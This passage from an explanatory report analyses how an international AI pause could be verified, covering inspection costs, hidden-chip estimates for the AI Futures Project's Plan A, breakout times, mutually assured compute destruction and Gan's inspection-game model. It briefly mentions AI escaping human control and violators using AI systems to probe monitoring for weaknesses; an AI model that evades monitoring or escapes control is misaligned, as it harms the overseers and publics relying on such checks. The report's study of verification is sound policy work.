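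Pausing chips early would help, because a run can't progress while inspectors investigate. If a declared data center with 100,000 H100s costs $5 billion and lasts four years, each idle week costs about $24 million. A treaty could compensate the owner for an occasional mistake, but probably not for false alarms every month. Monitors also need to know which chips to pause, so a pause can't stop a run at a site they haven't found.

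Even clear evidence of a forbidden run may not show who was responsible. A government could blame a company, and a cloud provider could blame its customer. Baker and colleagues propose a duty to report violations. A host government could normally spot a violation on its territory sooner than foreign inspectors could, so its failure to report one would suggest it was involved.

### What else inspectors would learn

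Faster detection generally requires more access, and states may refuse to give it. Daley argues that the information needed to check a training run also reveals secrets. Records of chip use could show how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. The risk of exposure grows as AI analysis improves, because inspectors can extract more from the same data, including data collected years earlier.

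In Daley's account, these problems reinforce one another. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which adds to the doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. A technical improvement in monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Researchers have responded by proposing checks that keep most of the information from inspectors. Baker and colleagues describe chips that let an inspector run an agreed test on a model without seeing its weights. They also describe small computing clusters that both sides can secure, where the inspected state limits what information leaves the cluster, perhaps to a yes or no. If human inspectors need to see more, Harack and colleagues suggest that volunteers could work in physical isolation. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on LessWrong,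 presents Cankaya's draft proposal for checking what runs inside a data center when neither side trusts the other.

These methods are meant to protect the most valuable secrets, models and algorithms. The locations of chips are less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Daley accepts the general approach but considers it unproven against a hostile state. Daley calls the necessary property "filterability", meaning that inspectors can confirm compliance without learning much else and the inspected state can check what they learned. One recent study measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but a whole treaty would involve much more. The underlying hardware is also not yet secure enough. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of the relevant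 security technologies.

More testing could settle some technical questions, such as what a sensor can detect, how much information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. Daley wants the United States and China to begin joint tests before they negotiate a treaty. The precedent is a group of scientists who developed methods for detecting nuclear tests. Their work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

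Tests of monitoring can't determine how much doubt a government should accept. Panda and McKeon warn against designing verification around the worst case, since someone can always imagine a violation that monitors would miss. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. According to Daley, the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left underground testing legal.

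## Scenarios and expert estimates of covert projects

The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit known for its 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, estimated how many chips a state could hide under a working agreement and how long it would then need to build something dangerous. It made these estimates, which the monitoring studies lack, for *AI 2040*, a policy scenario it released in July 2026. The scenario describes a US-China agreement, called Plan A, that delays superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field) from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

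*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes the timeline, in which the two governments reach the deal in 2029 and halt all new training runs while each locates the other's chips. Research resumes in 2030 under shared rules. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, the members stop for five years, a pause that Gan tests with a formal model. Careful progress toward superintelligence resumes in 2040.

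Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable once someone details how to carry them out. He calls this test "scenario scrutiny". Writing a scenario can reveal missing steps, and it makes the writers commit to numbers that critics can challenge. Writing a scenario can't show how likely it is, because the writers choose what happens. In Plan A, the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries pursue their own interests. Hamamoto reports that five members of the team gave estimates between 3% and 15% for the chance that Plan A happens.

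### How many chips a state could hide

Under the plan, companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, the accounting covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Chipmakers also declare their sales, and each government sends inspectors to the other's sites. In Hamamoto's summary, the governments still can't trace about 1% of sales, mainly because smugglers kept no records of their customers and some owners retired their chips. Analysts later find half of these chips using satellite images, and the governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest.

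Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gives a slightly lower figure of 98.5% of existing chips located in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox (2026), presenting an interview with Kokotajlo, say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that owners could declare. Epoch AI has traced about 78% of frontier chips to their owners without inspectors or compulsory declarations.

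These figures describe unlocated chips, regardless of who holds them. In a supplement on covert projects, the team also estimated how many chips one government could deliberately gather. It assumed that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement of the plan are competent. China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that monitors find the project later.

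Assuming competent enforcement is optimistic, given how late the United States noticed much of the smuggling to China. The median is just over twice the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch estimates smugglers had moved by the end of 2025.

The percentages are also easy to misread, because some are shares of the world's computing power and others are shares of China's. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the median project's 1.5 million is 0.75% of the total. China has about 8% of the world's computing power before the deal, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson. That would be 16 million H100-equivalents, and the median project would use about 9% of them. Alexander writes at one point that the United States could account for 98.5% of *China's* chips. If so, China would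 be hiding only 240,000 H100-equivalents, whereas 1.5% of the world's total would be 3 million.

### Why a hidden project would be slow

One branch of the story has a Chinese covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the median. The dates in this branch seem to imply that the project's AI would match top human experts around 2043 and reach superintelligence around 2044. In the branch where nobody slows down, AI automates coding in early 2030 and reaches superintelligence in early 2031. One reader asked why the covert project would need more than ten years to do one year of work.

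The team argues that computing power largely determines the speed of AI progress. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research, so the covert project would have 1/200 as much computing power for research as everyone else combined. By this stage AI systems would be doing much of the research, and they need chips both to run on and for their experiments.

A rough check is possible using a rule of thumb that Davidson attributes to the team: ten times as much computing makes the final stage, from automated coding to superintelligence, about five times faster. Applied in reverse, the rule gives:

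**time for the hidden project = time in an open race × (racing project's compute ÷ hidden compute)<sup>0.7</sup>**

The exponent is 0.7 because 10<sup>0.7</sup> is about 5. The time in an open race is one year. The right racing project to use for comparison is less clear, so the table gives results both for all research computing and for a single leading company with 20 million H100-equivalents. The 20 million figure is invented.

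| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Compared with one company's 20 million | Compared with all 100 million used for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 25 years | 77 years |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 13 years | 41 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 6 years | 19 years |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 4 years | 12 years |

Alexander says that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. The right-hand column is roughly consistent with this. But if one company with a fifth of the research computing could reach that point in a year, a hidden project of median size would need only about six years. The rule is a crude substitute for the team's model because it applies an estimate about larger amounts of computing to much smaller ones and leaves out the work needed to automate coding.

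Hardware failure could slow the project further. A reader responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that AI chips probably last only about five years in heavy use. If so, a project that can't replace its chips would have few left after ten years.

The deal's starting date may matter even more. Plan A begins about a year before AI automates coding, and the team considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins when coding is automated or later. Yet Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If that is right and governments follow the story's dates, the deal would start too late for the long breakout times to apply.

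### What leaked algorithms would change

Plan A requires developers to publish almost all their AI research, so that outsiders can spot dangers and no company can hide a breakthrough. A covert project could also use this research, including methods that the plan's members have agreed not to apply.

The team wants most permitted progress to come from adding chips, because a spy can copy an algorithm but not a data center. The team also expects companies to spend less on research if they have to give the results away. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, who led the work on verification, accepted in a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

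The covert project's prospects depend heavily on how much regulation slows algorithmic progress. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate MIRI cites, 500,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of 4.5 million after two years and 40 million after four. Reaching 40 million would take eight years if regulation halved the pace, and 40 years if it cut the pace to a tenth.

One commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. In the commenter's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method, and academics warn the American regulator that the company's model has somehow become smarter. By the time the two countries' regulators have discussed this, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a slightly better chatbot. Algorithms are harder to regulate than chips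 and factories, and a limit on them could plausibly erode this way because each improvement would be too small to fight over.

Nobody knows how much algorithmic progress could reduce the need for chips. Another critic pointed out that a human brain may perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the peak speed of one H100. By that estimate, 1.5 million H100-equivalents have the raw computing power of at least 1.5 million brains. No one knows how to use chips as efficiently as a brain uses its computing power, but a covert project might have a decade to learn.

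### When monitors would find the project

The team thinks monitors would very likely find a project as large as the one in the scenario. It is more confident that monitors would have found any such project by 2040, because it expects reliable lie detectors and ways to inspect computers without exposing their owners' secrets. This forecast depends on the technologies arriving on time and working against a government determined to defeat them.

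An estimate that detection is "very likely" is of little use without a time limit, and the time available depends on how long the project takes. If monitors have a 15% chance of finding the project each year, they have a 90% chance of finding it within 14 years, but only a 62% chance within six and 48% within four. If the team has overestimated the breakout time, it has probably also overestimated the chance of detection.

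Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the whole danger was overstated. One argued in the discussion that governments worried enough to sign such a deal would be too afraid of AI to cheat. Another replied that fear would lead them to agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain by going slightly above it. The first reader also estimated a more than 70% chance that espionage would uncover a covert project, assuming the major powers had already dismantled their chip industries.

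Many of the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they remain substantially uncertain about their estimates. They also think more work could improve the analysis considerably. Hamamoto reports even wider disagreement about what happens without an international deal. If the leading American company slows down only briefly, the members' estimates of the chance that AI escapes human control range from about 20% to 70%.

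The risk of a covert project is one reason Plan A has an end date. The other two reasons Alexander gives are that agreements between rivals tend to collapse and that improving technology will eventually let small groups train dangerous models on ordinary research computers. A pause of several decades would therefore need much better detection than one planned to end in 2040.

### Choosing the breakout time first

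Plan A's breakout time follows from its other rules. *AI Breakout Time* instead starts with a target breakout time and derives the rules from it, as the Iran negotiators did. It defines breakout time as how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one, meaning one that can improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack. The target is two to three years, meant to ensure that the true time is at least one year.

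The treaty's authority would adjust the limits as circumstances changed. Suppose the best permitted model, Model 8, is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and someone leaks a method that makes training 20% more efficient. The authority would then consider ordering Model 8's weights destroyed and making Model 7 the new limit. If someone released the weights of a model above the limit, nobody could take them back, so the authority would reduce the number of chips anyone may hold.

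The proposal estimates that AI is only one to two years from full self-improvement at current rates, so a pause at today's frontier would probably miss the target. It tentatively favors deleting at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, but it also estimates that models with published weights are only six to eight months behind. Deleting every model more capable than those would leave AI 18 to 32 months from full self-improvement, which might still be less than two years. Limits on chips and research would have to provide any further delay. Deletion is also hard to verify, since a government can't prove that it has kept no copy of a file.

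A larger problem is that nobody can directly measure the distance from a permitted model to a dangerous one without building the dangerous one. A supervised team could try to build one for a few months to see how far it got, but its work would create some of the capability that the treaty forbids, and the remaining distance would still be a guess.

Forecasts are the obvious substitute, but they vary widely even within one group. According to Hamamoto, when the AI Futures Project finished *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for AI matching human abilities in general was 2028, while the other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. The treaty's authority would have to answer a similar question.

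A target of three years would still leave monitors one year if the breakout estimate were three times too long. But by the rule of thumb above, uncertainty about how many chips China could hide changes the estimate by a factor of about six, even without counting algorithms. The target could still help negotiators compare two draft agreements, since the same errors would affect both estimates, but it is much less useful as a guarantee that monitors will have a year.

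Adjusting the threshold also takes time. A leaked method shortens the breakout time immediately, but the authority has to notice the leak, judge its importance and persuade governments to give up models that businesses already use. If that takes six months, a violator gets a six-month head start.

### A faster breakout from declared data centers

Davidson objects that Plan A holds back algorithms from about 2030 while the world keeps building declared data centers. Davidson compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry tinder. By Forethought's figures, the stock of computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

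Davidson calculates how quickly a violator with declared computers could reach superintelligence if the deal broke down, using the rule that ten times the computing makes the final stage five times faster. In 2033, the final stage would be 25 times faster than without the plan, so a process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040, it would be roughly 600 times faster and take less than a day. The exact multiples depend on extending the rule far beyond experience, but even a much weaker effect would leave governments little time to respond.

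As total computing grows, a hidden stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents therefore makes up a shrinking share of it, and a covert project falls further behind the permitted frontier. But the declared data centers also become more dangerous if someone misuses them. The banned algorithms add to this danger because a violator could use many of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough computing to attempt a violation, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

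Davidson acknowledges that the objection matters less to anyone who thinks the present race is almost certain to end in disaster. If the risk is already 99%, a faster race can't raise it much. But someone who puts the risk at 10%, because a shortage of computing power would naturally slow AI down, could think a failed Plan A would be far more dangerous than no plan.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

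Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal collapsed, the race might resume with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A therefore lets each side destroy the data centers that the other built after the deal, which would return both to roughly where they started.

The team calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would put its new data centers in Mongolia, within reach of China's forces, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other side to keep running. A country that broke the deal would lose the computers it needed to benefit from the violation. Hamamoto notes that, unlike nuclear mutually assured destruction, this arrangement threatens hardware rather than people.

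This works only if the detection lag and response time together are shorter than the breakout time, which could be two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought argues that even a few days could be too long, because a violator could copy its new model's weights elsewhere before losing the data center. The violator could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests that AI developers worldwide train their models to refuse such work.

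Destroying the computers might take too long as well. The violator could have secretly disabled the mechanism that shuts down the chips, or could have troops ready to defend the sites. A ban on its military presence nearby would help with the latter. A third power would complicate the arrangement. If Europe caught up and put some data centers within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States would have to rely on China to help stop a European violation.

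Davidson worries most that governments would choose not to act. The fear of retaliation that keeps the peace in nuclear deterrence would here protect the violator, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centers would expect to lose its own. To stop the rival from rebuilding quickly, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

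China would have less incentive to carry out the threat, because doing so would leave it weaker relative to the United States. Under Plan A, the United States would have slightly less than twice as much computing power as China in 2040. Both countries would keep their older computers outside the arrangement, and if both lost everything they had exposed, the United States would have ten times as much as China. China would therefore carry out the threat only if its leaders were convinced that the violation might cause a catastrophe for everyone.

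Letting AI systems order the destruction automatically when they detect a violation would remove the delay and the temptation to hold back, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. A reader replying to Forethought believed that good enough verification of computing would solve most of these problems. Verification would help greatly with detection, but it wouldn't make a government willing to act.

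### How the estimates compare

Breakout times in these proposals range from more than a decade to less than a day, mainly because the proposals start from different amounts of computing power.

| Source | Starting point | Forbidden result | Breakout time | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A's covert-project branch | About 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents in 2030 | Superintelligence | About 14 years | No date given; detection "very likely" |
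| Astral Codex Ten | 1.5% of computing power hidden | Decisive strategic advantage | More than 10 years | Not estimated |
| *AI Breakout Time* | Best permitted model | Self-improving AI, or help with a biological attack | Target of 2 to 3 years; at least 1 | Assumed to be well within the target |
| Forethought, for 2033 | Declared data centers | Superintelligence | About 2 weeks | A few days may be too long |
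| Forethought, for 2040 | Declared data centers | Superintelligence | Less than a day | Would have to be hours at most |

No row contains a measured detection lag. In the first two rows, slow monitoring could still be fast enough, provided the hidden stock is small and algorithms improve slowly. The last two would require almost instant detection, which is most plausible at declared sites with permanent sensors, but only if the violator hasn't tampered with the sensors.

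Davidson proposes limiting chips first and letting algorithms improve slowly. A violator would then have much less computing power available in declared data centers. However, better algorithms would probably leak to covert projects, whose chips would also make up a larger share of the world's total. Covert projects would benefit less if security were stronger or if the algorithms worked well only on very large clusters. The reader who argued for better verification in reply to Forethought also objected that progress in algorithms is less predictable and harder to govern than growth in computing.

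A stricter alternative is to dismantle the chip industry. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that rebuilding it and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would make an open breakout very slow. A member of the team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but a covert project with 100,000 chips would matter more. Such a project would fall behind the permitted AI systems under Plan A, but it might eventually overtake everyone if other AI development had stopped.

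Davidson is unsure whether limiting chips or algorithms is safer, but prefers to limit chips first because that is easier to reverse. If slow progress in algorithms turned out to be too dangerous, governments could build more data centers, though this would take time. If they built the data centers first and then found that they couldn't detect violations quickly enough, they would have to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world.

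## Formal models of the time left to respond

Research on AI verification often covers how to detect violations but not how to respond to them. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, leave open what should happen after a violation is discovered and what response would deter one. Game theorists have studied this problem in arms control since the early 1960s. In their models, a government decides whether to cheat by comparing what it would gain if it succeeded with what it would lose if caught, so monitoring can deter cheating even if it would miss most violations.

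### Inspection games

In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces a party that might gain by breaking the rules. *Compliance Quantified* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) develops the mathematics of these games for international agreements. It covers how likely inspectors are to find a violation, how soon they would find it, and when the prospect of detection is enough to deter it.

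Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, starts with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Passengers who think only about money will pay if the fine times the chance of being checked is at least the fare. If the fine is 20 times the fare, checking one passenger in 20 is enough, even though a fare dodger would go uncaught 19 times out of 20.

More generally, cheating stops being worthwhile at this threshold:

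**chance of detection needed = gain if undetected ÷ (gain if undetected + loss if detected)**

Both the gain and the loss are measured relative to complying. In arms control, inspectors must also detect a violation soon enough, so *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) added a *critical time*, the longest that detection can take if the agreement is to achieve its purpose. Later detection counts as a loss for the inspectors. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) traces the idea to the IAEA's estimates of how long a state needs to turn nuclear material into weapon components.

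Avenhaus and Krieger illustrate the threshold with a night watchman on a 12-hour shift. A theft takes 15 minutes, so the shift contains 48 possible thefts. If the thief would lose three times as much by getting caught as he would gain from the theft, the watchman needs a one-in-four chance of catching him, which means 12 rounds at random times. By the same arithmetic, a forbidden training run that takes a month would require three random inspections a year, and one that takes a week would require 13. This assumes that inspectors know the site and never overlook a run in progress.

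Keeping the timing of inspections secret also shortens the detection lag. Suppose a thorough inspection at the end of each year always reveals a violation, and inspectors make one extra visit during the year. If the violator can't tell when that visit happens and both sides play as well as they can, the average lag is 4.4 months. If the violator can watch the inspectors leave and start afterward, the lag is six months. With visible inspections, reducing the average lag to one month takes 11 extra visits a year.

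### How long a paused leader stays ahead

The critical time in these games is fixed. In Gan's model of an AI pause, it shrinks. Two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to stop improving their AI systems for 36 months but continue their safety research. If the leader finds that the follower is secretly advancing, it responds by restarting its own development. It keeps its lead only under this condition:

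**detection lag + response time, or the rest of the pause if that is shorter < the follower's catch-up time**

The time left in the pause matters because the leader will resume on the agreed date whether or not it has detected cheating. A follower that starts cheating two months before the end therefore gets only a two-month head start.

Catch-up takes longer than the six-month gap suggests. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through *diffusion*, meaning that it picks up methods the leader has already developed. At first diffusion provides 81% of its progress. But diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less and less as the follower gets closer, and the follower's slower research has to do the rest. If research speed stays constant:

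**catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ**

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. With *u* at 3.9 and δ at 13%, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and the follower again needs 12 months.

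That agreement is by design, because Gan chose the rate of diffusion to match the AI Futures Project's judgments of a six-month gap and a 12-month catch-up time. The model's own contribution is to project how the catch-up time changes as the pause goes on.

### Why the time shrinks

Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. The gap between the two countries' AI systems doesn't change while they comply, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 after two.

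Suppose monitors need ten months to find a violation and the leader can restart immediately. If the follower cheats from the first day, the leader restarts two months before the follower would pass it. If the follower waits a year and then cheats, it passes the leader after 8.61 months, about six weeks before the monitors detect the violation. In both cases, the monitors take the same time and the visible gap between the countries is the same when the cheating begins. A treaty with a fixed detection standard could therefore become unsafe without anyone breaking it. Gan suggests tightening the standard over time or scheduling an earlier restart.

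### How much monitoring deters, and what it may cost

Gan then asks whether both countries would choose to comply, using invented payoffs that are the same for each.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control over the outcome at 4. The two share control equally if both pause or both race, and a country that breaks out successfully takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one does and 40% if both race. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Survival with half the control is worth 3, so each country's expected payoff is 2.5 if both pause (90% of 3, minus 0.2) and 1.0 if both race (60% of 3, minus 0.8).

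Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Monitoring adds a chance, *p*, that the rival finds out in time and restarts, which leaves the cheater with the racing payoff. Cheating then has an expected payoff of 3.2 − 2.2*p*, compared with 2.5 for complying. Complying is at least as good once *p* reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. This is the inspection-game threshold, with a gain of 0.7 from cheating undetected and a loss of 1.5 from being detected.

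The chance of detection depends on how intensively the countries monitor and how long they have. If findings arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* per month of cheating, and the response window is *w* months:

**chance of detection in time = 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>**

At a rate of 0.05 per month, for example, the chance is 45% in a 12-month window but only 25% in a 5.74-month window. Reaching 32% requires *mw* to be at least 0.383, so the minimum rate is 0.383 ÷ *w*, and halving the window doubles the monitoring needed for deterrence.

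Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher if both pause than if both race. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times *m*, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 findings per month. The rate needed for deterrence, 0.383 ÷ *w*, stays within this limit only if the window is at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the *critical window*.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings per month needed | Value of pausing, after monitoring costs |
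|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The table assumes an instant response, so the window equals the catch-up time. The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date at which both countries would still choose to cooperate. By month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but paying for the monitoring would leave each country worse off than racing, which has a payoff of 1.0.

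Even before that date, cooperation in the model is possible but not guaranteed. Mutual racing is also stable throughout, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

### Deterrence without prevention

Weak monitoring is enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause. It takes 31 months on average to produce a finding, and a country that cheated would have a 68% chance of passing the leader before then. But the country would risk losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, so its expected loss would exceed its expected gain.

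A government that wants its rival to have no reason to cheat can accept a 32% chance of detection. But if a single successful breakout could be catastrophic, it would also want monitoring that works when deterrence fails. To cut a cheater's chance of success to 10% in a 12-month window, monitors would need 0.192 findings per month, six times the rate needed for deterrence. At Gan's prices, this would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. The most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives a 49% chance of detection at the start of the pause. They would pay for a 90% chance, the IAEA's standard for the most sensitive nuclear material, only if monitoring cost less than a third as much.

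Deterrence also depends on the potential cheater giving the outcomes the same values as in the model. If its leaders valued a successful breakout at 5.0 instead of 3.2, deterring them would take a 62.5% chance of detection, which the countries wouldn't pay for even on the first day. Leaders who underestimated the monitors' ability to detect cheating would be just as hard to deter.

### What moves the date

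| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Response takes one month | 14.8 |
| Response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Follower has the leader's computing power, still six months behind | Never begins |
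| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |

The cost of monitoring has the largest effect. Halving it cuts the critical window to 3.45 months, and the agreement lasts until month 31.8. After that, too little of the pause remains for a cheater to catch up, so the game no longer applies. Each month of delay between a finding and the restart also shortens the agreement by about four months, and governments could easily spend a month or two arguing about the evidence.

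An agreement is harder to sustain between countries with similar computing power. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement can't start at Gan's baseline price, but it can at half that price, because 4.4 months is then longer than the critical window of 3.45 months.

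This matters for any agreement with China. In the baseline, the follower does its own research at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. By Forethought's figures for Plan A, China would have about 8% of the world's computing power, and therefore at least 8% of the leader's. Two of Gan's other cases roughly correspond to 7% and 18%, and cooperation ends after eight months in the first and two and a half months in the second. If China could use its chips about as well as the United States, these dates would be more relevant than month 18.9.

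If the countries are equal in capability too, neither has a gap to close, so any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. Gan then has to assume how large a lead would be decisive. Cooperation holds until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but never begins if six months is enough.

The leader could also cheat. In the main example, the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond, although the leader's computing power is also growing. If that time shrinks in the same way, and a 12-month lead is decisive, cooperation again ends at month 12.4.

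Better security would lengthen the follower's catch-up time. Halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 months to 14.9. Reducing the follower's own research speed by a quarter, which might be possible with export controls, raises it to 13.5 months.

The countries can also make the agreement more valuable by committing the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's simulation, this reduces the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% in the payoffs, which raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and the countries will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

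The simulations also show why governments might want the pause to last. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month mutual pause with safety research lowers it to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. But these figures assume that all danger ends when the first country reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the second country continues and remains dangerous until it also reaches that level, the chance is still 79% with a 24-month pause.

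### Is passing the leader decisive?

The calculation treats the leader as having lost once the follower passes it during the pause, which Gan questions. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months of the pause. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen systems, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, at month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody left to learn from, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace.

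If only the first to reach that level gains a decisive advantage, this follower gains nothing decisive by cheating, and the shrinking window doesn't threaten the agreement. Month 18.9 matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it for a cyberattack before the leader recovers. That is plausible, but the model covers only research speed and provides no evidence about how governments could use AI. The simulation is less reassuring about a stronger follower, which would slow down less after taking the lead.

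A related simplification is that detection at any point in the window restores an equal race. In practice, a leader that found out after 11 months of a 12-month window would have almost no lead left, and would probably be in a worse position than one that found out after two months.

### Would the leader really restart?

Deterrence fails if the follower expects the leader to do nothing. In the example, restarting is worth 1.0 to the leader and waiting is worth 0.6, so the leader's threat to restart is credible. Compared with waiting, restarting gains 1.2 in strategic value but loses 0.6 to development and 0.2 to added risk to survival.

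If the other numbers stay the same, the leader prefers to wait once the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds 53%. In Gan's simulation of the AI Futures Project's scenario, that chance is 80%. A leader who believed this figure would rather let the follower get ahead than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. The follower could predict this, so even perfect detection wouldn't deter it.

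Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. With the scenario's risks, the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation holds from then until month 10.4. The countries would have to get through the first six months without effective deterrence.

Lower risk doesn't necessarily make cooperation last longer. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the threat to restart is credible from the first day. But the countries have less to gain from a pause and will pay less for monitoring, so cooperation ends at month 0.1. The baseline risk falls between these two cases, and cooperation lasts longer than in either. Gan has no evidence for how much governments value survival or control, and describes month 18.9 as conditional on the chosen inputs, not as an estimate of how long a treaty would last.

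Restarting is also the only response in the model. A leader that found restarting too dangerous might try sanctions or sabotage instead, which would have different drawbacks and delays.

### Compute growth and false alarms

In Gan's model, the follower cheats with its entire normal research program, whose computing power keeps doubling. A covert project limited to hidden chips would probably be much smaller, and if chip tracking kept it from growing, its catch-up time would not shrink during the pause. Gan's figures better fit a country that misuses its declared data centers, but the model doesn't account for the faster detection that monitors could expect there.

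Computing power also grows at the same rate whatever the treaty contains. An agreement that stopped the production of AI chips would prevent this growth from shrinking the time left to respond, but it would also mean giving up the other uses of those chips. In the model, this makes a limit on chips valuable even if neither country is cheating.

The model assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, a false finding could restart the race between two countries that were both complying. If the chance of a false finding were 1% per month, the chance of at least one during a 36-month pause would be 30%. If every false finding led to a race, the expected value of pausing would fall from 2.5 to about 2.0, before subtracting monitoring costs.

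Avenhaus found that false alarms can also undermine compliance in a simple inspection game. They harm the inspector as well as the inspected state, so an inspector who is confident of compliance does better by not inspecting, and the state then does better by cheating. Full compliance is therefore not stable unless the inspector credibly announces an inspection plan in advance and sticks to it. The countries in Gan's model avoid this problem because they pay for monitoring before either decides whether to cheat. A treaty could do something similar by funding a permanent inspectorate that no member can cut back when there is no sign of cheating.

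Two other omissions probably make Gan's dates too late. The model applies the risk of catastrophe only at the end and doesn't discount later payoffs. If catastrophe could happen during the pause, or if countries discounted later payoffs, late detection would hurt the cheater less, and deterrence would take more monitoring. On the other hand, Gan considers only one decision at a time. Countries that expected to renew the agreement repeatedly might cooperate for longer, because by cheating they would lose future benefits too.

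### A nuclear comparison

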